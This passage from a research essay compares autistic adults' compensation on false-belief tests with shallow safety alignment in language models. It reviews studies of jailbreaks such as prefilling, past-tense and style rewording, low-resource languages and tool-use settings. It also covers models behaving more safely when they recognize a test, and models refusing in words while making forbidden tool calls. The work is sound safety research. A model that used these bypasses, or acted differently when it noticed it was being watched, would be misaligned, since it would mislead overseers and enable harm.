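The groups were equally good at explaining the stories, and the autistic adults did not take significantly longer over them. When the puppet took the ball away, the non-autistic adults looked in advance towards where the actor wrongly believed the ball was, but the autistic adults did not. Neither group did this when the ball was still in the other box, perhaps because people find it hard to set aside their own knowledge of where something is. Wu and colleagues therefore left that pair of films out of their main analysis.

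The eye-tracking data contradict much of Heyes's explanation. While the actor faced away, both groups looked at the puppet about eight times as long as at her head, so the non-autistic adults had not missed what happened to the ball. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at any of the key events. The autistic adults also anticipated the actor's reach, without being asked to, in the familiarisation films and in both kinds of true-belief film.

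However, the study does not show that the autistic adults' difficulty was specific to false beliefs. If it were, the gap between the groups should have been wider in the false-belief films than in the matched true-belief films, but it was narrower (0.12 versus 0.18). The overall difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). The interaction between group and type of belief was not significant either, although the researchers had calculated that 17 people per group would be enough to detect an interaction of the size they expected.

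Wu and colleagues suggest that following a true belief also requires some theory of mind, which could explain why the autistic adults scored somewhat lower in both the true-belief and false-belief conditions. A slightly weaker tendency to anticipate people's actions, which is part of what Heyes proposed, would explain the scores equally well. The two groups scored equally in the familiarisation films, which is evidence against this second explanation, but those films were shorter and simpler.

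Wu and colleagues also simplified the false-belief film, which reintroduced an old problem. Their puppet took the ball straight out of the first box, so that box was both where the actor believed the ball to be and where it had last been. Someone who only tracked the ball would have scored well. Wu and colleagues reply that such a person would have looked at the other box when the ball moved there, and neither group reliably did. But the non-autistic adults showed a non-significant tendency to do so (p = .068), so ball-tracking may account for part of their success.

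Onda and colleagues' study avoids this problem. They showed 48 short animations to 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. An agent watches an object go behind one of two bushes and then turns round. In the false-belief films, the object crosses to the other bush without the agent seeing, so the agent believes it is behind one bush when it was last behind the other. Non-autistic adults looked towards the side where the agent believed the object to be (0.19), and autistic adults showed no preference (−0.04). In the true-belief films, non-autistic adults scored 0.27 and autistic adults 0.15. The gap between the groups was about twice as large for false beliefs as for true ones, a pattern missing from Wu and colleagues' results.

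Participants in this study thought their task was to pull a lever towards the object as soon as it reappeared, and their reaction times gave a second measure. Non-autistic adults took 587 milliseconds when the object appeared where only the agent expected it, and 655 when it appeared where neither they nor the agent expected it. The agent's false belief seems to have prepared them to see the object where they did not expect it themselves. Autistic adults took 694 and 700 milliseconds, so the agent's belief made almost no difference to their reaction times. Each group had 20 people, so the result needs replicating, but it is the best available evidence that the difficulty concerns false beliefs in particular.

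### Children with autism and with two genetic syndromes

Perhaps autistic adults fail the looking test just because it is harder than the spoken one. A good way to check is to try to find people who do badly on spoken tests but well on the looking test.

Ellis, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children with Cornelia de Lange*, may have found children with the opposite pattern, who fail spoken tests but do well on a looking test. They tested 22 autistic children, 34 non-autistic children, 9 children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome and 9 boys with fragile X syndrome. Both syndromes are genetic conditions that often involve intellectual disability and many autistic characteristics. On three spoken false-belief tasks, the non-autistic children did better than every other group, and most children with either syndrome scored at or near zero. On the looking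 test, the autistic children scored lower than all three other groups, and the children with the syndromes did about as well as the non-autistic children.

Autistic children who understood more words did better on the spoken tasks (τ = 0.36), but vocabulary was not related to their looking scores (τ = −0.07). This fits the idea that some autistic people use language to work out answers to spoken questions, and that language does not help them anticipate an action in a film. Unlike the adults in the other studies, these children struggled with both tests, perhaps because many had not yet developed such strategies.

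The study has serious weaknesses. The non-autistic children did not look ahead reliably in the true-belief films, so Ellis and colleagues could use only the false-belief films and had no matched control for how well the autistic children anticipated actions in general. Each syndrome group had only nine children, and neither scored significantly above chance, so the opposite pattern is at most a promising lead.

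Non-autistic people can also get low scores. Of the 34 non-autistic children, 12 scored at or below chance. Gliga, Senju and colleagues (2013) found in *Spontaneous Belief Attribution in Younger Siblings of Children on the Autism Spectrum* that three-year-olds with a family history of autism differed from other children on a similar test, whether or not they turned out to be autistic. The test can compare groups, but it cannot show whether a particular person has a hidden difficulty.

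### What a comparable test of a language model would need

These studies give the probe prediction moderate support in people. Several groups of autistic adults answered spoken questions as well as non-autistic adults, but their eye movements showed little sign that they anticipated what someone with a false belief would do. However, the prediction is about a deficit behind good social behaviour, and these adults did well on a spoken test. Wu and colleagues had ADOS scores for 16 of their autistic adults, seven of whom scored below the threshold for autism. Those seven may well be compensating, but they are too few to show whether good social behaviour and poor anticipation occur together. A stronger test would show the eye-tracking films to people like the high compensators in the 2018 study.

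A language model refusing a plainly worded harmful request is like a person answering a spoken question about Sally, because the model was trained to do so. The probe must therefore be one that the model cannot pass with trained refusals, and its items must be new to the model. Wu and colleagues did not show participants the actor's choice, so that they could not learn a rule from it. A developer who trains a model on a published probe gives the model a chance to learn such a rule.

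The test also needs an equivalent of the true-belief film. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a researcher rewrites them in an unfamiliar form, the researcher should rewrite harmless requests in the same form. If the model misunderstands the harmless requests, the form may simply be too difficult. If it answers them well and also answers the harmful ones, the problem lies in how it deals with harm. A model that refuses both kinds may look safe, but it has not told them apart. The researcher should then test directly whether the new form affects harmful requests more than harmless ones, since the result of this comparison was unclear in Wu and colleagues' study.

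Finally, researchers need evidence that the probe works, which non-autistic adults provide in studies of autism. In one kind of film, even the non-autistic adults showed no preference, so Wu and colleagues did not treat the autistic adults' result as a sign of difficulty. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, had the same problem with brain imaging, because neither autistic nor non-autistic adults showed the predictive response she expected in brain regions for theory of mind.

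Language models have no such comparison group, because no model is known for certain to understand harm. But researchers can build a model that certainly does not, by training it to refuse only when particular words appear. If that model passes a probe, then passing the same probe is only weak evidence that any other model understands harm.

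## Refusals that rest on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues used two probes that get past a model's trained refusals, a token-by-token comparison with the base model and prefilling. They released the paper as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at a machine learning conference in 2025. Most of their measurements come from Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, and Gemma-7B, which Google released in 2024. Both are small and far behind current models, so the results describe an older generation, and newer models need to be tested separately.

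### Refusal openings in models without safety training

Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers. When asked plainly, the safety-trained Llama model gave no harmful answers and the safety-trained Gemma model gave them 2.1% of the time. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

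To test whether these phrases matter or are only a habit of style, the researchers began the base models' answers with refusal openings. They tried five openings, and the table gives the share of harmful answers for three.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base model | Gemma-7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

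The base models did about as well on this test as the safety-trained Gemma model when given the most effective opening. They had learned from pretraining how text usually continues, and people who begin by declining usually don't go on to help. A bare apology worked less well, perhaps because someone may apologise for a delay and then help.

A developer could therefore get most of the visible refusals just by making a few opening words more likely. But the experiment shows only that this shortcut exists, and safety training might also have changed the rest of the answer.

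### Measuring the change at each token

To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position in the answer. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety-trained model and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the base model, the divergence at position $t$ is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

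where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they differ more.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply at each step. At the first token, the base model refuses with probability 0.05 and the safety-trained model with probability 0.95. The divergence between them is about 2.65, using natural logarithms. Once a harmful answer is under way, the base model continues it with probability 0.92 and the safety-trained model with probability 0.90. The divergence is then only about 0.003, so the two models would behave almost identically from that point.

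The real measurements showed a similar pattern. Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests and gave both models the request and the answer up to a given token. At each position, they measured how much the safety-trained model's predictions for the next token differed from the other model's. For both Llama and Gemma, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

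However, KL divergence counts every difference between two models, including those unrelated to safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for tokens that a base model favoured more than its safety-trained counterpart did. The most frequent were punctuation marks, line breaks and common words. Over the course of an answer, the number of these tokens fell from about 45 to 35 on harmful requests, but also from about 30 to 25 on harmless ones. Part of the concentration in the first few tokens may therefore come from general training in how to answer people. The comparison is also slightly imprecise because the base model and the trained model came from different versions of Llama 3.

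The divergence also does not always fall to almost nothing. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues found that it dropped from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. A direct test of whether refusals depend on the first few tokens is to start the model's response past its usual opening and see whether it can still refuse.

### What happens after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues ran this test on safety-trained models by prefilling their answers with the first tokens of a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens caused most of the increase, and the next 35 added only about 15 percentage points.

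Safety training still gave some protection, since 43% of the answers were harmless even after a harmful opening of 40 tokens. But this protection was far weaker than ordinary testing suggested.

This can happen because the probability of a harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so training can make it tiny by shrinking a single factor. In the extreme case, the first harmful token has a probability of 0 and every later one a probability of 1. The model then never produces the harmful answer by itself, but always completes it if someone else supplies the first token.

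Chance can also take a model past its usual opening. A program normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can get different answers. Suppose a model starts with something other than a refusal with probability 0.01, and a harmful answer then follows with probability 0.9. Suppose also that answers opening with a refusal are never harmful. The probability that one answer is harmful is

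$$0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$$

or 0.9%. If someone samples 100 independent answers, the probability that at least one is harmful is

$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^{100} \approx 0.60$$

or about 60%. Now suppose that training had also taught the model to recover, so that harm followed a non-refusing opening with a probability of only 0.05. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 would then be about 5%. A test with one answer per request would hardly distinguish the two models, because both would seem safe more than 99% of the time.

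Repeated sampling under varied settings weakened Llama-2-7B's refusals, with an attack success rate of 54.9% in tests by Qi and colleagues. Those settings also change the probabilities, so the result doesn't reflect the arithmetic above alone. In the same paper, they trace some of the harm done by fine-tuning to the early tokens.

### Why safety training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this reliance on the first few tokens to how models are trained. People who write example answers have no natural reason to begin a harmful one and then refuse halfway through, so the examples rarely show a model how to turn back. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it produces itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice recovering from one.

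The preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), from a different team, found that the features distinguishing a preferred answer from a rejected one often lie in the early tokens. A model trained on these comparisons can learn much of the preference from the beginning of each answer.

Two accounts from 2026 try to derive mathematically why refusals depend on the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* starts from the fact that text becomes easier to predict once it is under way. "Autoregressive consistency" is the tendency of a model that writes one token at a time to continue in the direction it has already taken.

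This tendency limits how much a model learns from the later tokens of a refusal. When a model trains on example answers, the upward push on the score of the correct token is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. For example, if the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word a probability of 0.98, the push is 0.98 on the first word and 0.02 on the later one. Training therefore mainly changes the opening, since the base model can already supply the rest.

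The proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1. In measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. This is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible. But a token with a probability of 0.5 still produces half the maximum push, so the effect should be weaker in real training than in the proof.

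Based on the same account, the researchers expected that failures could also begin partway through an answer. They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B with an attack that takes effect in the middle of an answer. It succeeded more than 75% of the time, even though the answers had opened as refusals. Opening with a refusal therefore makes a model likely to keep refusing in normal use, but does not guarantee that it will.

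Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, approaches the question through the goal of training. He considers a model $P_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that training adjusts to minimise

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the expected harm of the model's answers, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The second keeps the model close to the base model so that it does not lose its other abilities. Let $h_t$ be the harm one would expect from the whole answer after seeing its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the part of the training signal for harm that comes from position $t$ is

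$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that would make a token more likely. The covariance measures whether tokens that would become more likely lead to more or less harm. If the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and that position provides no training signal about harm.

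In the earlier example, the expected harm is 0.009 before the answer begins. It falls to 0 after a refusing opening and rises to 0.9 after any other. If each answer is either harmful or harmless, the opening accounts for about 90% of the variation in harm, and the rest of the answer accounts for about 10%.

If the first few tokens completely determined whether a response was harmful, the later tokens would account for none of the harm. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing can change the outcome, and he proves that positions beyond it get no training signal from harm. On this view, shallow safety alignment is the best way to meet the goal developers set, so more data or longer training of the same kind would not make the alignment deeper.

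The result is weaker when the opening determines most but not all of the outcome. Young then proves only an upper limit on the signal at each position, and this limit shrinks with the square root of the position's share of the variation. If a single later token carried the remaining 10% in the example, its limit would still be about a third of the opening's.

All positions in an answer share the same parameters, so training on the opening can change later probabilities as a side effect. Young shows that past the harm horizon these changes are unrelated to harm. He recommends measuring how likely a model is to return to a refusal at various points, because a high KL divergence late in an answer does not by itself show that the model can recover. His proofs do not cover training methods that act on a model's internal activity.

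Bach and colleagues offer a third explanation, that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence everything after them. They also lowered the scores of tokens that were likely under the base model while Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers, and the success rate of a short prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This is good evidence that the probabilities of later tokens affect safety, but weaker evidence about why training left them as they were. The intervention pushed the model much further from its base model than safety training had, even at the start of the answer.

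### Newer models and commercial services

The weakness persisted after Llama 2. Bach and colleagues tested prefilling on four models that anyone can download, two from Meta and two from Alibaba. They also reported each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score | Attack success rate with prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.0% | 90.1% |
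| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 73.0% | 96.1% |

The rate for Llama 2 is lower than Qi and colleagues found, probably because the two teams used different requests and openings. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, and comparing models within the table is more informative. The three newer models have more knowledge than Llama 2, but they were much easier to lead into a harmful answer.

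This fits one part of the ability prediction, that more capable models will have just as large a hidden deficit. But Llama 2 probably had unusually heavy safety training, as the jailbreak results suggested. The other part of the prediction is that more capable models will be better at ordinary refusals. We can't tell whether the newer models were better without knowing how often the models refused the same requests when put plainly.

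Larger models have this weakness too. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that prefilling raised the attack success rate of OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B from 0.6% to 25.1% by the strictest scoring method and from 46.9% to 84.4% by the most lenient.

In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described safety alignment in current models as shallow, though it cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 paper for this. The paper's own trained model is an exception. It assesses the request before committing to a decision, and its divergence from its untrained counterpart is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. Changing the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, so safety still depended heavily on one point in the output.

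There is little public evidence on whether refusals in the strongest commercial models depend on the first few tokens. Calculating the KL divergence requires a model's probabilities and those of its base model, and companies that sell access to their models rarely provide both. The evidence for shallow safety alignment therefore comes almost entirely from downloadable models, most of them small.

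Prefilling has also become harder to test on some commercial services. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommended it to developers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* as a way to get answers in a fixed format or keep a character consistent in role-play. This support ended with Claude 4.6, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Agno, a software company whose tools connect to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, its newest models return an error if a developer tries to prefill an answer, and developers should put their instructions in the system prompt instead.

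This removes the most direct way for a customer to bypass a refusal at the start of an answer, but it does not make the model better at recovering from a harmful start. Anyone running a downloadable model can always choose how an answer begins, because no company controls their access to it.

### Scripts that depend on the opening

Rehearsed social scripts can also depend on how a conversation opens. An autistic person might plan to ask a colleague about her weekend, expect to hear that it was nice, and then ask what she did. If the colleague says that her father has died, the planned question no longer fits. The person may feel for her deeply and still not know what to say. Similarly, when a refusal depends on its first few tokens, the model keeps refusing only if its response starts as expected.

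A social script fails when another person does something unexpected. In prefilling, the request is plain and familiar, but someone else has unexpectedly written the start of the model's own answer. Human conversation has no close equivalent. A person whose script has failed may also notice and can pause or ask a question, whereas the model often continues the harmful answer fluently.

Another difference is that models have trouble with the start of a refusal, and even a base model can usually continue one that has already begun. An autistic person who has rehearsed an opening often finds that part of the conversation easy and has difficulty afterwards, when they can no longer plan for the other person's replies.

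Whether refusals are shallow in Livingston and Happé's sense depends on what the model understands about the request. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, argue from experiments on models' internal workings that models often reject harmful requests without deep reasoning, which makes them vulnerable to disguised harmful requests. Prefilling cannot show what a model understands, because the model might detect that a request is harmful and still continue an answer already begun.

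Of the five predictions, the probe prediction is the best supported here. The safety-trained Llama and Gemma models gave almost no harmful answers in ordinary tests, but the token-by-token comparison and prefilling both exposed a weakness. Other researchers were already using prefilling to attack models when Qi and colleagues did their work, so the weakness was not a complete surprise. Qi and colleagues also found a lack of change in the later tokens, which may or may not reflect a lack of understanding.

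The novelty prediction succeeds too, but only in the weak sense that the models did worse on unfamiliar material.

The comparison with autism predicts failure in general, but not where it occurs. It gives no reason to expect that five tokens would account for most of the damage, or that a refusal opening would be enough to make a model without safety training refuse. Explanations based on next-token prediction and training gradients account for both. The two mathematical accounts came after those results, so fitting them is only weak evidence, but the one based on autoregressive consistency also correctly predicted that failures could begin in the middle of an answer.

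Qi and colleagues supplied refusal openings only for harmful requests, so their results lack the equivalent of a true-belief film. A researcher could add one by giving a safety-trained model a harmless request, such as help with a cover letter, and starting its answer with a refusal. If the model kept refusing, the opening would be controlling the answer whether or not the request was harmful. If it wrote the letter anyway, the request would still be influencing the answer after the first few tokens.

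## Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording and settings

Prefilling changes the start of the answer but leaves the request unchanged. The novelty prediction is that refusals will also fail when the request has an unfamiliar form or setting.

### How favourable a setting is the ADOS?

Livingston and Happé expect people who rely on shallow strategies to do well in an ADOS session but struggle in everyday life. Their evidence for the struggle is mostly autistic people's self-reports. Adults with a good outcome say they find it hard to keep up in new, fast-moving situations, and some people diagnosed late describe having burnt out. The diagnostic manual DSM-5 includes the general idea that symptoms "may not become fully manifest until social demands exceed limited capacities", but as guidance for clinicians rather than as a measured result.

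Self-reports are good evidence that everyday situations feel harder, but they can't show how much a person's behaviour changes between settings. Measuring that would require observers to rate the same people in each setting. The 2018 study of adolescents came closest, and in it high compensators also got better ratings from their parents than low compensators did. People may also avoid the hardest situations, for example by taking a job with few social demands. Their everyday behaviour could then look good even if their strategies would fail elsewhere. The clinical basis for the novelty prediction is therefore plausible but lightly tested.

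### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. Competing objectives arise when a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. Mismatched generalization arises when pretraining enables a model to handle a kind of input that its safety training does not extend to, so the model may fail to refuse harmful requests in that form.

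Their clearest example of mismatched generalization was a harmful request written in a computer encoding that looks like random letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned enough of the encoding in pretraining to follow the request, but their safety training had probably never included anything like it. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The models are now out of date, but the account is still a standard explanation of jailbreaks.

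Mismatched generalization and the clinical account predict much the same failures, but for nearly opposite reasons. Shallow compensation fails in a new situation because the person has difficulty understanding it, whereas a model with mismatched generalization understands the new form of a request well enough to answer but fails to refuse. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that larger models might become more vulnerable, because they would understand more forms that safety training had not covered.

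### Familiar styles and unfamiliar tenses

In *When Style Breaks Safety* (ICLR 2026), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested a much more ordinary change of wording than an encoding. They studied style words, which have nothing to do with the harm in a request. In "create a list of healthy snacks", for example, the topic is healthy snacks and the rest is style. The researchers gave 36 models 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard tests, each with and without its style words. Of the 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the style words were present. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly related to the effect.

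A user who sends a chatbot only a topic is doing something unusual and asking for less than in a full request, so some of the difference may come from models not knowing what the user wanted. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing one style with another. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless requests, phrased as requests for either lists or poems. Attack success then rose sharply for harmful requests in the style each copy had been trained on.

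This counts against the novelty prediction, because the familiar style raised attack success more than the unfamiliar one did. The same pattern appeared in the OLMo models, whose training data is public. Style words that raised attack success were more common in that data than style words that did not. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate common styles with harmless requests. Counting a familiar style combined with a harmful topic as new would make the prediction almost impossible to refute, because nearly every request is new in some combination.

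A well-practised social rule can misfire in a similar way. Someone who always answers "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" may say it to a doctor while in pain. But non-autistic people do this too, and the clinical account concerns strategies that fail because a situation is new.

A second result from the same study fits the novelty prediction better, because refusals learned in one style carried over only partly to another. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless requests for poems raised its attack success rate on harmful requests for poems by 39 percentage points. The rate still rose by 17 points when the researchers added ordinary safety examples, but it fell slightly when they instead added 50 safety examples phrased as requests for poems.

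Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can also get around refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one past-tense attempt at each, and 88% when the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each. The last figure was 65% when a stricter model judged the answers.

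They also tried the future tense as a comparison, since it changes the wording about as much as the past tense does. It drew fewer harmful answers from all eight models in the main experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests in the past tense and 5% in the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat historical questions as more innocent.

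If the second reason is right, the rewriting changed more than the form of the request. People have good reasons to ask how something happened, so a past-tense question may suggest a different purpose. The judges checked whether each answer served the original harmful request, which helps hold the harm constant, but the models received only the rewritten question.

Two other findings suggest that the refusals depended on surface cues. The refusals held up better on topics such as harassment and disinformation, probably because those requests contain more telltale words. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 5% of the mixture, the attack success rate on new past-tense requests fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. It had learned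 to refuse past-tense requests without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Languages with little training text

Translating a request keeps its content nearly the same, so it tests how a model handles unfamiliar wording better than changing the tense does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion believed that refusals generalize well across languages, but later results are mixed.

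*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small models from Alibaba, Google and Meta in 23 languages, grouped by how much text in each appears on the web. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, such as English and Japanese. They refused 78.9% in a middle group that included Arabic and Hindi, and 43.9% in six languages with little text, such as Swahili and Khmer.

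The researchers also gave the models harmless requests in every language. In the last group of languages, the models refused only 9.8% of these, so they were not refusing at random out of confusion. Refusals of harmful requests fell more in some models than in others. Google's Gemma still refused 70.3% of harmful requests in those languages, compared with 28.8% for Alibaba's Qwen.

Other evidence points to a smaller problem. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translating a request into one of four low-resource languages now rarely produces a harmful answer on its own, and that language had no significant effect on harmful answers in any individual model. Language did affect how often models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which used human ratings, found that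 safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

*LSR* (2026), by contrast, reports that refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. Its requests used framings that a native speaker might naturally choose, so the framing may have changed along with the language. A rare language can still greatly reduce refusals, but the size of the drop depends on the model and the test.

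### From chat to tools

Developers increasingly let models act through tools, programs a model can call to search records, send money or change a file. Most safety training and testing uses chat, so tool use tests whether refusals carry over to a new setting.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, health care, education and law. Each request came in three versions: ordinary chat, tools available, and tools plus extra pressure to comply. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data. The table shows how often five models refused harmful requests in chat and how often they made a forbidden call on the same requests when they had tools.

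| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to a forbidden call with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted what it did with tools. Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but with tools Qwen's refusals failed more than twice as often as Llama's. Extra pressure raised Qwen's failure rate to 65.7% and left Llama's unchanged, so the ordinary tool setting accounted for most of the failures in both models. On harmless requests, the program flagged at most 3.4% of each model's runs.

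The versions with tools also used different wording, because they mentioned the tools, so we cannot separate the effect of the new setting from that of the new wording in these figures. Models also differ in how readily they use tools. Command R looks safest in the table, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) avoided the first weakness by comparing a model's words and actions in the same interaction. In February 2026, they tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the strongest available at the time. All six sometimes refused in words but made a forbidden tool call anyway. This happened in 21% of GPT-5.2's interactions and 2% of Claude's. Adding a safety reminder to the developer's standing instructions reduced the problem, but 219 cases remained across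 the six models.

However, the researchers scored only the final message, after all tool calls had ended. In some cases the model may have retrieved sensitive data, identified it as sensitive and then declined to pass it on. That is still a failure, because the model should not have retrieved the data, but it is less strange than refusing a request while carrying it out. Five of the seven scenarios in each field also used jailbreak techniques, so the failures do not come from the setting alone.

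Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested tool use in different languages. A user asked for help with something harmful and gave the URL of a web page about it, and the model had to decide whether to fetch the page. Across ten models, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and an average of 67.4% in six other languages.

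Harmless requests again served as a control. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, a Nigerian language. They did so for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The models understood what the user wanted in both languages but distinguished much less between harmful and harmless requests in Igbo. This is the best support for the novelty prediction so far, although a model can still refuse after fetching the page.

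### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

Another reason standard safety tests may favour models is that a model may recognise them as tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance. Models also refuse more often when their written reasoning mentions being tested. Changing the internal activity linked to recognising a test changes how often a model complies with harmful requests, so the relationship appears to be causal.

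The effect does not always favour safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes model reasoning that mentions a safety test from reasoning that mentions a test of ability, such as following instructions. Mentioning a test of ability predicted compliance.

People in an ADOS session also know they are being assessed and may make a special effort. Their good behaviour could come from that effort, the easy setting or both. Livingston and Happé stress the setting. The novelty prediction is also about the setting, so a fair test on models needs familiar and unfamiliar requests that look equally like tests.

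Wu, Leow and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing*, seem at first to offer a human comparison. They showed about 60 non-autistic young adults films like those in the eye-tracking studies of false belief. When the participants watched passively, they did not look towards the place where the actor wrongly believed the object was (−0.05, no different from chance). They did look there when the researchers asked them to work out silently what the actor would do next.

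But "evaluative" here means that viewers had a reason to care what the actor would do, not that they felt assessed. Everyone also watched passively first, so practice may have helped. The passive films differed slightly from those that had worked in earlier studies.

The silent question is more like the safety reminders in the tool studies. Cartagena and Teixeira reminded models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, which raised the share of interactions in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call from 31% to 73%. In both studies, a prompt led people or models to use an ability they already had. The people in Wu and colleagues' experiment were not autistic, so needing a prompt is not in itself a sign of compensation.

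### Missing the harm or failing to act on it

A model may fail to refuse a reworded harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but does not act on it. The clinical account suggests the first cause, since a learned social rule fails in a new situation largely because the person cannot easily tell what the situation requires.

Aziz and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations by examining their models' internal activity. They used well-represented languages to derive a score for how strongly that activity marks a request as harmful. The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in languages with little text. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one. But harmful requests scored lower overall in languages with little text than in well-represented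 ones.

Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In Swahili, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 1. Harmful and harmless requests in Swahili are still easy to tell apart, but about half of the harmful ones no longer score high enough for a refusal. When Aziz and colleagues raised the scores artificially, refusals returned in many cases, but not all.

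Models' written reasoning also suggests that they often recognize a harmful request and comply anyway. In an exploratory analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, Cartagena and Teixeira found that in 222 of 254 cases, the model identified the attempted manipulation in its reasoning and then went ahead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar pattern in OpenAI's early reasoning models. In summaries of their reasoning, the models acknowledged that a past-tense request might be harmful, but they often answered because the question was about history. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, but these cases are hard to explain if the models had missed the harm.

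Not recognizing that a request is harmful may explain more of the failures caused by style. In Xiao and colleagues' study, models that put more attention weight on the style words than on the harmful topic tended to show larger increases in attack success (a rank correlation of 0.46). Attention weight is only a rough guide to what a model has recognized.

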